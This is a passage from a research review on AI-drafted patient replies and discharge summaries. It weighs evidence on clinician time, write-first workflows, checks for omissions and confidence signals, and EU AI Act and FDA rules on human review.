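In a five-week pilot at Stanford in 2023, clinicians saw each patient's message with an AI-drafted reply and could start from the draft or from a blank reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 162 clinicians used the draft for 20% of replies on average. They spent as long reading and writing as before, although they felt less mental load and exhaustion. In another trial in the review, which covered 10,679 replies by primary care physicians, access to drafts increased reading time and reply length but didn't change the time spent replying. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that a later study found a saving of about 20 seconds, or 7%, per message, but that the effort of reviewing drafts might offset the gain.

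The Dutch study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* timed reading and writing separately. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians at a hospital in Groningen sent 919 replies and could start each one from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. They started from the draft for 58% of the replies, but in more than half of those they kept less than a tenth of the draft. Only about a quarter of all replies therefore contained much of the model's text.

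| How the clinician replied | Replies | Time before starting to write | Writing time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started blank | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Started from the draft, kept under 10% | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| Started from the draft, kept 10% or more | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

These are medians, so the columns don't add up. Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft wrote for 14 seconds less than those who started with a blank reply, but they spent 19 seconds longer reading before they began. The four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who kept the draft also sent longer replies (54 words against 34), so their patients received more text for about the same total time. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the two groups of replies may have answered different kinds of questions.

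In Groningen and at Stanford, the draft was already on the screen when clinicians chose to start from a blank page, so this was not a write-first workflow. A clinician could read the draft, decide to start again, and still leave out whatever it had omitted. To make clinicians write first, the software would have to hide the draft until they had written something.

The time spent reading drafts isn't wasted, because clinicians seem to reject many of the bad ones. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they didn't. Incomplete answers to the patient's question were 8 percentage points less common among the drafts they used. Clinicians who read first can evidently notice some omissions, at least in a short reply to a question they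 have just read.

The largest study measured how long patients waited rather than how long clinicians worked. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) reports an analysis of 983,154 first replies at Columbia University Irving Medical Center between March 2023 and May 2025. The hospital introduced Epic's drafts in December 2024. Adoption was associated with an 8.6% increase in turnaround time, but turnaround was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft.

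The shorter turnaround doesn't necessarily mean that drafts saved work. A message can wait four hours for a reply that takes one minute to write, and clinicians may use drafts mostly for simple questions they would have answered promptly anyway. The tool didn't reduce after-hours work overall. For messages that arrived outside working hours, using a draft was associated with a 4.52-percentage-point higher rate of after-hours replies, perhaps because a draft makes it easier to answer from home.

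### How much would clinicians have to change?

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) estimated the work of editing without timing anyone. They collected 146,000 conversations in which a clinician had replied to a patient, kept about 144,000 for training models, and drew their test cases from the rest. An AI judge compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message and counted what the clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply.

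Small models with no special training drafted replies to 300 real messages that paid experts had answered. The drafts covered 26% of what the experts wrote, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched the experts' replies. Training the models on past replies raised the matching share to 15% but lowered coverage to 16%. Clinicians would then have less to delete but more to add, which is worse if the main worry is omissions.

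These figures overstate how much clinicians would edit, because a clinician can accept a reply they would not have written. Two of the Boston oncologists, writing without drafts, barely agreed on what a reply should include, so a colleague's reply would also score badly as a draft. But a clinician who accepts such a reply can also miss an omission. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant, a question she would not have been asked if the physician had saved time by accepting the draft.

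Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that his colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially if physicians need to change less than 30% of it, and that changing 75% may take longer than writing from scratch. The team has not yet measured editing time.

Newer drafts may need less work than those in the timed studies. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. On a four-point scale of perceived editing effort, Epic's drafts averaged 2.38, while those from a hospital-managed system using Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.41. As drafts improve, reading first should become faster, so clinicians will lose more time under a rule that makes them write first.

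### Time saved on discharge summaries

There is less data on time for discharge summaries. Physicians using MedAgentBrief at Stanford saved 2.9 minutes. Doctors in Kyoto finished summaries about a minute sooner when they edited a draft than when they wrote alone, but that difference could be due to chance.

Many clinicians believe that drafting with a language model saves them time, but researchers have measured a saving for far fewer. *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-week pilot at a Dutch academic hospital, where 21 residents and four physician assistants generated 379 drafts inside the EHR. They copied text from the draft in 58.5% of admissions, but the researchers could trace the model's text in only 29.1% of final letters, so in many cases the clinicians must have rewritten or removed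 what they copied. 86.9% of users said that the tool reduced their documentation time. That is around 20 clinicians, since at most 25 answered, and nobody timed them. Nadalini and colleagues say that accurate timing remains difficult but will be necessary.

A draft may save no time even if it is as good as a physician's own writing. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated drafts for 24 cases on a scale where 5 meant their usual practice. They gave the drafts 4.86 for quality and 4.79 for time and effort saved. According to the paper, the drafts didn't save time because physicians remain responsible for the report and have to check all of it, however good it is.

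Clinicians may still like drafts because starting from existing text is less tiring than writing from scratch. That would explain why Stanford's pilot reduced exhaustion without saving time. A write-first rule would bring back some of that effort even if it added only a minute, so a hospital that measures only time will underestimate how much clinicians dislike the rule.

### What happened when clinicians had to supply the text

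At KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario, therapists had to write scratch notes, brief jottings made during a session, before a model could turn them into formal visit notes. For *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians there, ten of whom had tried two such tools for three weeks each. One was Microsoft's Copilot and the other was a small Llama 3 model trained on the centre's past notes.

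Some therapists, especially those who visited schools, normally wrote very little during a session and relied on memory. Others feared that the model would invent details if given their usual shorthand. They therefore wrote fuller notes just for the model, sometimes close to the finished note. One therapist who was already typing up her scribbles concluded, "I may as well just type it into SOAP format", the standard layout of the final note.

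The therapists then had to correct the result. One model changed a statement that a child was anxious into one that the child had anxiety, a diagnosis the therapist was not allowed to make. Another therapist found that both models had dropped her recommendations. A third estimated that she bypassed one of the tools 50% to 75% of the time, often because she had no energy left to fix another note. The study relied on interviews and did not measure how long the extra writing took.

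This counts more against polished entries than against writing first. The therapists had to give the model enough text to produce a whole note. A resident who writes first to check a draft can use any shorthand, because the model writes from the chart and nobody else has to understand the entry. For Joan Pettit's resident, "CT 6/12, HF ref, skips tabs" is enough of a reminder of the second scan, the referral to the heart failure clinic and the missed tablets.

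*Editing with AI* has the best data on how long writing and editing take for the same questions. Nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. They took an average of 52.0 seconds to write an answer from scratch, 27.9 seconds to edit a GPT-4o draft and 46.4 seconds when they told the model how to change its draft.

Editing was faster mainly because the surgeons left most drafts unchanged. They changed 34 of the 144 drafts in the editing condition, and those took 50.2 seconds each, about as long as writing. The other 110 must have taken about 21 seconds each. When the surgeons gave the model instructions, they needed an average of 2.6 per answer, and each answer took 85.3 seconds. The model sometimes deleted the wrong sentence.

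A surgeon who wrote an answer in 52 seconds and then read the model's version in 21 seconds would take about 73 seconds, or 2.6 times as long as editing. This estimate is rough. Both figures include reading the patient's question, which the surgeon would do only once, but comparing two answers probably takes longer than reading one.

The surgeons' accounts partly support writing first. One said that when writing from scratch she always wondered, "Am I forgetting something?" With a draft, surgeons focused on what to cut or change, and they added new content to only 14 of the 144 answers. But worrying about omissions didn't prevent them, since raters found the answers written from scratch less complete. Those answers averaged 90 characters, compared with 335 for those that started from a draft. To benefit from writing first, a surgeon would have to write down what mattered and then also use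 the model's text.

Suppose a resident needs ten minutes to write a discharge summary alone and seven to edit a model's draft. A resident who writes the whole summary and then spends four minutes comparing it with the draft takes 14 minutes, twice as long as reading the draft first. A resident who spends one minute on a list before editing takes eight. With six patients to discharge, writing full summaries adds 42 minutes to the day and writing lists adds six. These figures are invented, but under most plausible ones, writing the full summary would still add much more time than writing a list.

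### Instructions, delays and locks

A hospital could ask clinicians to write first or make the software require it. Instructions alone often fail. The nurses who were supposed to double-check medicines independently almost never did so, and even in the supervised trial by Everett and colleagues, some physicians didn't follow the procedure.

Software can require clinicians to take a step, but it can't ensure that they think about the reply while doing so. In Groningen, clinicians had to complete an online course before they could use drafts, and the EHR didn't let them send a draft without opening it for review. These rules prevented drafts from going out unseen but didn't require clinicians to consider what was missing from them.

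The best evidence on stronger designs is an online experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which having people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance about as much as making them wait 30 seconds for it. No study has compared the five methods below in an EHR, so the table gives reasoned guesses about how clinicians would evade each one.

| Method | Likely evasion | Log data that would show it |
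|---|---|---|
| A line in the training | Opening the draft straight away | The draft opens before the clinician has typed anything |
| An on-screen reminder | Clicking it away | Dismissal within a second or two, with no typing before the draft opens |
| A delayed reveal | Doing something else until the draft appears | No activity in the patient's chart during the wait |
| A required short entry | Typing a full stop, "see notes" or a stock phrase | Nearly identical entries for different patients |
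| A full locked draft | Pasting in an old note, or signing without reading the model's version | Large pastes, or a model draft open for only a few seconds |

A line in the training takes almost no time, but it lets clinicians skip the step in complicated cases as well as simple ones. A reminder appears at the right moment, though a resident who sees it at every discharge will soon dismiss it without reading it. During the 30 seconds of a delayed reveal, the resident might open Pettit's radiology report, but on a busy ward they are more likely to answer a message about another patient.

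When an entry is required, the software hides the model's draft until the clinician has typed something, then saves that text and shows it next to the draft. The saved entry is locked, meaning it can't be changed after the draft appears, but the clinician can still revise the summary. Without the lock, a clinician could type a full stop, read the draft and then fill in the entry to match. The model must also finish its draft without seeing the entry.

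A full locked draft gives the most material for comparison, but a resident who has just finished a summary has little reason to read another one. If the resident signs without opening the model's version, the extra writing takes time and the model can't help catch omissions. The resident might also paste in an earlier progress note to get past the lock, and the result would look like independent work but repeat any mistakes in that note.

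To detect these evasions, a hospital needs the time each document was opened, the entry as the clinician first saved it, the draft as it appeared and the signed text. The Groningen study shows that much of this is practical. It used the EHR's audit log to time each step and measured how many words the draft and the final reply had in common. The same measure could expose copying in an entry written before the reveal. Near-identical wording would suggest that the clinician had already seen the draft, perhaps because it had arrived by email overnight, as with MedAgentBrief.

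A hospital could also track individual facts. *Actionable Feedback* divides the changes between two versions of a note into "atomic edits", each containing all the changes made for one reason. A similar method, applied to the entry, the draft and the signed summary, could show whether the resident kept the line about the second scan or deleted it after seeing that the model had left it out. Yale's students may have lost details that way.

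Logs are easy to misread, however. The Groningen study excluded cases in which a clinician took more than ten minutes to start a reply, because the clinician had probably been interrupted. On a ward, a long gap could equally mean careful thought or a phone call to the patient's family. A short entry can also be useful, as the six-word entry for Pettit is. Residents would learn to pad their entries if a hospital counted words, so it would do better to look for the same entry repeated for many patients.

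### Saving the rule for where it matters

Hospitals could require writing first only for the passages where a missing fact would do the most harm. Before the software shows a draft discharge summary, the clinician could answer three short questions: what the GP must do, which results are still outstanding, and what the patient said that isn't in the chart.

Whether a physician should write before reading the draft could depend on what the patient's message asks. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how physicians changed AI drafts. Messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A physician already spending several minutes on an abnormal result adds little time by first typing one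 line about what the patient should do. For scheduling, writing first would waste time, and it would be better to give the model the correct appointment times.

*Editing with AI* suggests another way to concentrate doctors' time, which is to have trained nurses or counsellors check most answers and send the risky or unclear ones to a doctor. The doctor could then write a reply to those before reading the model's draft. This depends on the nurse or counsellor recognising the risk, and a draft to a nauseous patient may look routine even though it leaves out a question about pregnancy.

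The rule could also apply only to trainees, who need practice in deciding what belongs in a summary. But trainees write many of the summaries. They were 21 of the 25 users in the Dutch discharge pilot, so the rule would still cover most of the work in a hospital like that one. A hospital could limit the rule further, to trainees' first few weeks on a ward or to patients they have looked after long enough to remember well.

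Finally, the software could require a full locked draft for a small random sample of discharges. If writing in full takes seven extra minutes, doing it for one discharge in 20 adds an average of 21 seconds per discharge. This would protect few patients directly, but the hospital would learn how often the model's drafts omit facts that clinicians include when they write alone. The sample should be random because busy clinicians would choose easy cases.

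A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 5 of 50 drafts lack a follow-up task that the clinician had written down, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. With 30 of 300, the range narrows to about 7% to 14%. Clinicians may also write more carefully when they know they are in the sample, and the comparison can't reveal facts that both they and the model missed.

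## Which other safeguards work against over-reliance?

Software can take over some of the checking that a write-first rule requires of clinicians. It can warn them that advice may be wrong, link each statement in a draft to its source, or search the chart for facts the draft left out. Only the chart search looks for omissions like Joan Pettit's nodule, and so far it probably finds only some of them.

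### Warning signals

A warning signal shows the clinician how far to trust a particular piece of advice. Training physicians in the weaknesses of language models did not fully protect them from flawed advice, and a warning has the advantage of appearing next to the advice. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is the registration of a randomised trial of one such signal. The researchers wrote it before enrolling anyone, so it contains no results.

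Under the plan, physicians diagnose six written cases in about 75 minutes. They receive a ChatGPT recommendation for each case, and the researchers insert serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group sees only the text of the recommendations. The other group also sees ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each case.

Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating sets the signal's colour. The signal is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%.

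Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the signal is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 75% average just under 92%, so the signal is orange even though one model's rating is well below 90%. Turning the signal red whenever any rating fell below 90% would catch that case, but it would also raise more false alarms.

A false red signal wastes time and may lead a physician to reject good advice. After a few false red signals, physicians may start ignoring them all. A false green signal is more dangerous because it reassures the physician when the advice is wrong. The design keeps a standard safety warning next to the green signal, but people tend to stop reading a warning that is always there.

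A green signal will be false when all three models accept the same mistake. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology and combined some of the models into groups of three. Without reference material, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer to 5.9% of the questions on average.

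One group consisted of large models from three developers. Its majority vote failed on 14.5% of the questions, including 7.0% on which all three models gave the same wrong answer. A warning based on disagreement would therefore have missed about half of the group's errors. When the models also received text from a radiology reference site, the group got 13.0% of the questions wrong, including 9.0% on which the models were unanimous.

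Wind and colleagues also measured confidence by asking each model the same question repeatedly and checking how consistent its answers were. Without reference material, average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. In the Lahore trial, models rate their own confidence instead. Those ratings may better distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, because the trial's models are stronger than most of those Wind and colleagues tested.

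Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for other models to detect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models had high confidence in the wrong answers they shared, though there were few such answers. Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right, but weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

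A good result in the Lahore trial could overstate how well the signal would work on real errors, because the trial uses errors that a researcher has inserted into otherwise sound advice. The three models may easily detect these and still miss the kind of error that language models make themselves. The same physicians also see both the accuracy figure and the colours, so the trial can't show which of the two made a difference.

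Another planned trial would use warnings to decide which diagnoses a clinician needs to review. The China National Center for Cardiovascular Diseases' *Scalable Clinical Oversight of Large Language Models Via Uncertainty Triangulation* describes a system that checks for disagreement between models, inconsistent answers from the same model and weaknesses in its reasoning, then sends doubtful diagnoses of heart disease to physicians. This could save a lot of time, but a wrong diagnosis that passed all three checks might get no careful review.

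Traffic lights suit a diagnosis better than a discharge summary, which can be right about 40 facts and wrong about one. A single orange light on Pettit's draft would not show the resident where to look. Software could colour each sentence separately, and the sentence about the clinic appointment might well turn red, but this would not flag the omission of the nodule because the draft has no sentence about it.

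### Links to sources

Scout, Duke University's chart-search tool, links every claim in its answers to the source passage in the record. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, compared working with Scout to working with the EHR alone. Seven senior physicians from different specialties each designed a realistic task, such as preparing a patient's case for a meeting of cancer specialists, and chose ten patients whose charts they knew. Twenty staff, including physicians, nurses and transplant coordinators, each did one specialty's task for all ten patients, five with Scout and five without, for a total of 200 cases. The researchers randomised whether each participant started with or without Scout.

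With Scout, the average time per case fell 37.6%, from 9.67 minutes to 6.03. These times included writing prompts and waiting for answers, and the researchers had told participants to verify their work. Participants also found the tasks less demanding, but thought they had performed slightly worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more confident about information they have found themselves.

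Senior physicians then scored the documents from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance, without knowing which had involved Scout. Gao and colleagues had decided in advance to call Scout non-inferior if they could rule out a loss of more than half a point, and Scout met that standard on all three measures. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher with Scout (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61) and relevance 0.05 points higher (−0.33 to 0.43). Completeness was 0.84 points higher (0.44 to 1.24), so the documents written with Scout probably left out less.

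An average can still hide a rare but serious failure. If a tool turned one document in 20 from an 8 into a 0 and left the others unchanged, the average would fall by 0.4 points, which is less than the half-point margin.

The physicians who scored the results had also written the cases, which helps because someone who knows the patient is more likely to notice a missing fact. But each specialty had only one evaluator, so the scores depended on that person's idea of a good answer. An evaluator who had overlooked a nodule when preparing the case would not have marked anyone down for leaving it out. The evaluators also gave overall scores instead of listing omissions, and Gao and colleagues leave a detailed analysis of omissions to future work.

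The trial also doesn't show what the links contributed, since no one used Scout without them. Scout might have saved just as much time without links. To find out whether links help people catch mistakes, researchers would have to plant errors in the answers and remove the links for half the participants.

Links help only if clinicians open them. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, physicians summarising complex cases with a chart-overview tool opened an average of 2.9 links per chart review, with case averages ranging from 0.9 to 5.8. Clinicians who tried a similar feature in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* liked being able to check only the statements they thought important. This is sensible when time is limited, but it works badly for errors in statements that look unremarkable, such as a mention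 of a routine clinic appointment.

A link can also make a wrong statement more convincing, as it seemed to do for physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. The sources were often about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence to settle the question. But links also helped when physicians were wrong and the model was right. Physicians then adopted the model's answer 76.9% of the time if a source seemed to support it, and 34.0% of the time if none did.

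The physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so the study doesn't prove that the links changed their minds. Sources may have looked most convincing on questions where the wrong answer was plausible even without them. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should show whether a source proves a statement or merely covers the same topic.

A missing fact has no link, so a clinician who checks links can find an omission only by accident. If the link on "CT: no clot" opens the full radiology report, the resident may notice the omitted nodule while checking for the clot. The resident probably won't notice it if the link opens only the passage about the clot, as Scout's links to notes do.

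Software could instead list the documents the draft doesn't cite. That would reveal a report the model had left out entirely, but it wouldn't help Pettit. Her draft cites the CT report for the absence of a clot, so the report wouldn't be on the list.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes another way to make a linked summary more complete. For patients with heart failure, the model answers a fixed set of questions about the disease and links the details to their sources. In a pilot, physicians often reviewed charts faster with these summaries and were no less accurate. Fixed questions should prevent the model from omitting the diuretic. But a list written for heart failure is unlikely to cover lung nodules, and any such list will miss many incidental findings.

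### Searching the chart for what is missing

To find an omission, software has to decide which facts in the chart belong in the summary and then check whether the draft includes them. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make that decision based on what clinicians had included in the past.

The researchers took 5,000 admissions with hospital courses written by clinicians, mostly before language models came into wide use. GPT-5-mini compared each of the 2.9 million sentences in the patients' notes with the hospital course and marked whether the course stated it directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. A smaller model then learned to predict which sentences clinicians would include, using each sentence's wording, its position in the notes, how often it was repeated and what else had happened during the admission.

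For a new patient, OmitEHR scores every sentence in the notes and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. A language model checks each of these against the draft. The sentences that the draft doesn't cover are the candidate omissions, with the highest-scoring ones first:

candidate omissions = 100 highest-scoring sentences − those the draft covers

If Pettit's notes contained "7 mm nodule right lung, repeat CT in six months" and OmitEHR gave it a high score, the resident would see that sentence next to a draft that omits the nodule. The search takes under 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, depending on the model.

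Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 drafts by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one of them judged 141 of the 250 candidates (56.4%) to be clinically meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71 (28.4%). Lin and colleagues also tested a version in which GPT-5-mini scored each sentence's importance without learning from past summaries. The figures for that version were 33.2% and 6.8%, so past summaries seem to be a better guide to what matters than a general model's scores.

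In 24 of the 25 drafts, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed. Stanford's physicians reported omissions in only 25 of 100 drafts from MedAgentBrief, which also uses Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two tools and their patients differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people notice far more omissions when software points to them. It could also mean that people readily agree when asked whether a particular fact is missing. The review included no decoys, such as trivial sentences or facts the draft already covered, which would have shown how often the clinicians wrongly said yes. Each candidate omission also came with a short explanation by a language model, which may have influenced the clinicians.

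The review measured how many of the suggestions were useful, but not how many omissions OmitEHR missed. Clinicians would have had to read whole records to count those, and the records averaged about 580 sentences per admission. In a separate test, the top 100 sentences contained only about half of those that GPT-5-mini had marked as included in clinicians' summaries. Many of the rest probably repeated the same facts, so the actual loss of information is likely to be smaller.

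A more basic weakness is that OmitEHR learns from clinicians, who leave things out too. If doctors treating heart failure often forgot to mention incidental nodules, the model would learn to rank nodules low and so wouldn't warn the next doctor who left them out. Hospitals could partly correct for this by training it on summaries that specialists had checked, or by adding a separate search for recommended follow-up, like Epic's for radiology reports.

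OmitEHR also defines "covered" broadly. A sentence counts as indirectly covered if it supports something in the draft and adds a value or a time that the draft doesn't give. OmitEHR shows only sentences that the draft doesn't cover at all. If Pettit's draft mentioned a small lung nodule but left out the repeat scan in six months, the check could count the radiologist's sentence as covered and not show it.

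### Why a general AI check misses omissions

A hospital could more simply ask a second model to read the chart and the draft and report any problems. The AI reviewers tested by Fox and colleagues were good at spotting false statements but scored only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, where guessing would score 0.5.

Their per-fact procedure gives the reviewer something specific to look for. One model lists the facts in the consultation transcript without seeing the note, which yields about 39 facts. Another removes weak or duplicate entries and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. A third checks whether each remaining fact is in the note. If a critical fact is missing, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, the software flags the note and names the fact.

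Both the list and the separate checks matter. When Fox and colleagues gave a reviewer the list but asked for one overall score, they got only about a third of the improvement. One missing fact among nearly 40 barely changes an overall score. Notes with an omission covered 92.9% of the facts on average and sound notes 95.3%, so a cut-off between them can't catch many omissions without also flagging many sound notes.

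The procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the sound notes. It caught 39.7% of the omissions that Fox and colleagues had graded critical. A simpler version, in which one model lists and checks the facts in a single step, flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the sound notes, but it doesn't identify the missing fact. It costs about $0.05 per note, compared with $0.45 for the full procedure.

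At these rates, the absence of a flag gives a clinician little reassurance. Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission. The full procedure would flag 37 of these and 23 sound notes, so a flag is well worth following up. Of the 940 unflagged notes, 113 (12%) would still have an omission, compared with 15% of all notes before the check.

The error rates also changed when Fox and colleagues moved from notes with a single planted error to 261 notes from commercial scribes. The full procedure flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier review had confirmed no errors. Some of the alarms on this second group may have been correct, because the earlier review was strict about what it counted as an error. A hospital would still have to test any such tool on its own notes before deciding when it should raise an alarm. Fox and colleagues use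 AI reviewers commercially, so they have an interest in the subject, although their results are not very favorable to such tools.

OmitEHR uses the same basic idea by checking 100 sentences one at a time instead of checking broadly whether anything is missing. The task is also harder, because a hospital chart may contain hundreds of sentences that repeat and contradict one another, while a consultation transcript contains a few dozen important facts.

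### How the safeguards compare

The table includes write-first drafting. No study has tested all of these safeguards on the same documents, so it can't rank them.

| Safeguard | Error it targets | Evidence | Clinician time | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signal | Wrong advice | Trial design from Lahore University of Management Sciences, for diagnosis | Probably seconds, or longer after a red signal | The models share a mistake and the signal is green |
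| Links to sources | False statements | Gao and colleagues found faster work of similar quality with Scout, but did not test the links separately | Not measured separately | A missing fact has no link |
| Ranked list of possible omissions | Facts in the chart but not in the draft | Lin and colleagues: at least one of two clinicians confirmed 56.4% of candidates, and both confirmed 28.4% | Not measured, with up to ten candidates to read in the review | Facts that clinicians often leave out may rank low |
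| Per-fact AI check | Facts in a transcript but not in the note | Fox and colleagues: flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of sound notes | Little, unless there is a flag | Most omissions raise no flag |
| Write-first drafting | Anchoring, and omissions the clinician can recall or find | Small differences in average accuracy for diagnosis, and no comparison with reading first for clinical notes | Perhaps a minute for a short list, and much longer for a full summary | The clinician forgets the fact too, or deletes it after reading the draft |

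Researchers have tried a few combinations of safeguards. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered first and then saw the model's answer with links to its sources. Everyone followed the same steps, so the study can't show whether the combination works better than either safeguard alone. Penda's clinics in Kenya combined writing first with coloured alerts. Their notes improved, but there was no clear effect on patients' health. At Stanford, MedAgentBrief checks its drafts for hallucinations and adds links, but the pilot had no control group.

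For discharge summaries, the most promising untested combination is probably a short list written by the clinician, followed by a search for omissions. The two cover different gaps, since the resident can write down that Pettit skips her tablets, and the search can find a nodule in a report the resident never opened. Each suggested addition should link to its source so that the resident can check it before adding it to the summary.

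The resident should write their own list before seeing the candidates, because the candidates could become the new anchor. Ten suggestions on the screen can look like a complete list of what is missing. The resident might then miss anything the suggestions left out, as students in the flight experiment missed events that their aid did not announce.

Combining the clinician and the software helps more when they miss different things. Suppose each would recover half of the follow-up tasks that a draft leaves out. If their misses are independent, together they will recover three-quarters. But OmitEHR was trained to identify what matters from clinicians' summaries, so it may well miss the same tasks as the clinician, and together they would then recover not much more than half.

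Lin and colleagues suggest that the software could also send the candidates back to the drafting model, which would revise the text before the clinician saw it. This would take no clinician time, but it could add clutter, since both reviewers rejected 109 of the 250 candidates. A trial could randomly assign residents to receive either the revised draft or the original with the list of candidates, then compare how many follow-up tasks were missing from the summaries each group signed.

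## What do laws and official guidance expect of the clinician who signs?

Regulators in Europe, the United States and Australia all rely on a clinician reviewing the model's text, or at least being able to review it. None of the laws and guidance documents discussed here requires the clinician to write anything before reading that text. They differ mainly in which tools they cover and in their requirements and recommendations for hospitals and vendors.

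### The EU's AI Act

The current text of the AI Act's article on human oversight, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a company that supplies a "high-risk" AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias. The supplier can build safeguards into the software or specify ones for the hospital to put in place.

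Article 14 doesn't directly require the clinician to do anything. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026) explains that the organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it. Article 14 also doesn't specify whether writing or reading comes first. It does set a procedure for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A vendor could include a write-first step among its safeguards, but it isn't obliged to.

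In December 2026 no hospital has to comply with Article 14 yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules just before they would have started to apply, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by existing EU product laws, including those on medical devices.

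Even then, Article 14 will cover only some drafting tools. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI in the second group is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an assessment by an outside body. The Act doesn't extend these product laws to anything they didn't already cover. A tool that omits Joan Pettit's nodule would therefore normally have to count as a medical device, or be part of one, to be high-risk. It isn't enough that the omission could harm her.

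The clinician's signature doesn't change the classification, since human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to a passage of the draft guidelines that Data Protection Report quotes. Validaitor, a compliance company, says that "drafting notes the clinician signs" usually falls outside the high-risk category, while suggesting diagnoses or treatments in the note usually falls inside it. If that is right, the classification depends on what the tool is for. The draft guidelines' chapter on regulated products doesn't settle the matter, since its examples include lifts and thermostats but no clinical drafting tool.

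Hogan Lovells explains that under a further change, proposed by the Commission in December 2025, only a few of the Act's provisions would still apply to medical devices. Article 14, which requires human oversight, is not one of them. But in the amending law, the European Union expects product laws treated this way to adopt equivalent requirements eventually, so a duty of human oversight could return through the medical device rules.

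### The FDA's condition of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains which tools for supporting clinicians' decisions do not count. Such a tool must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
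- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The FDA includes patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can meet these conditions. In one example, software collects possible follow-up instructions and medicines to help a clinician assemble the papers. A tool could therefore qualify if it found Pettit's nodule in the radiologist's written report, but not if it measured the nodule on the scan. None of the examples is an ambient scribe, but a tool that only records what happened and recommends nothing is presumably even less likely to count as a device.

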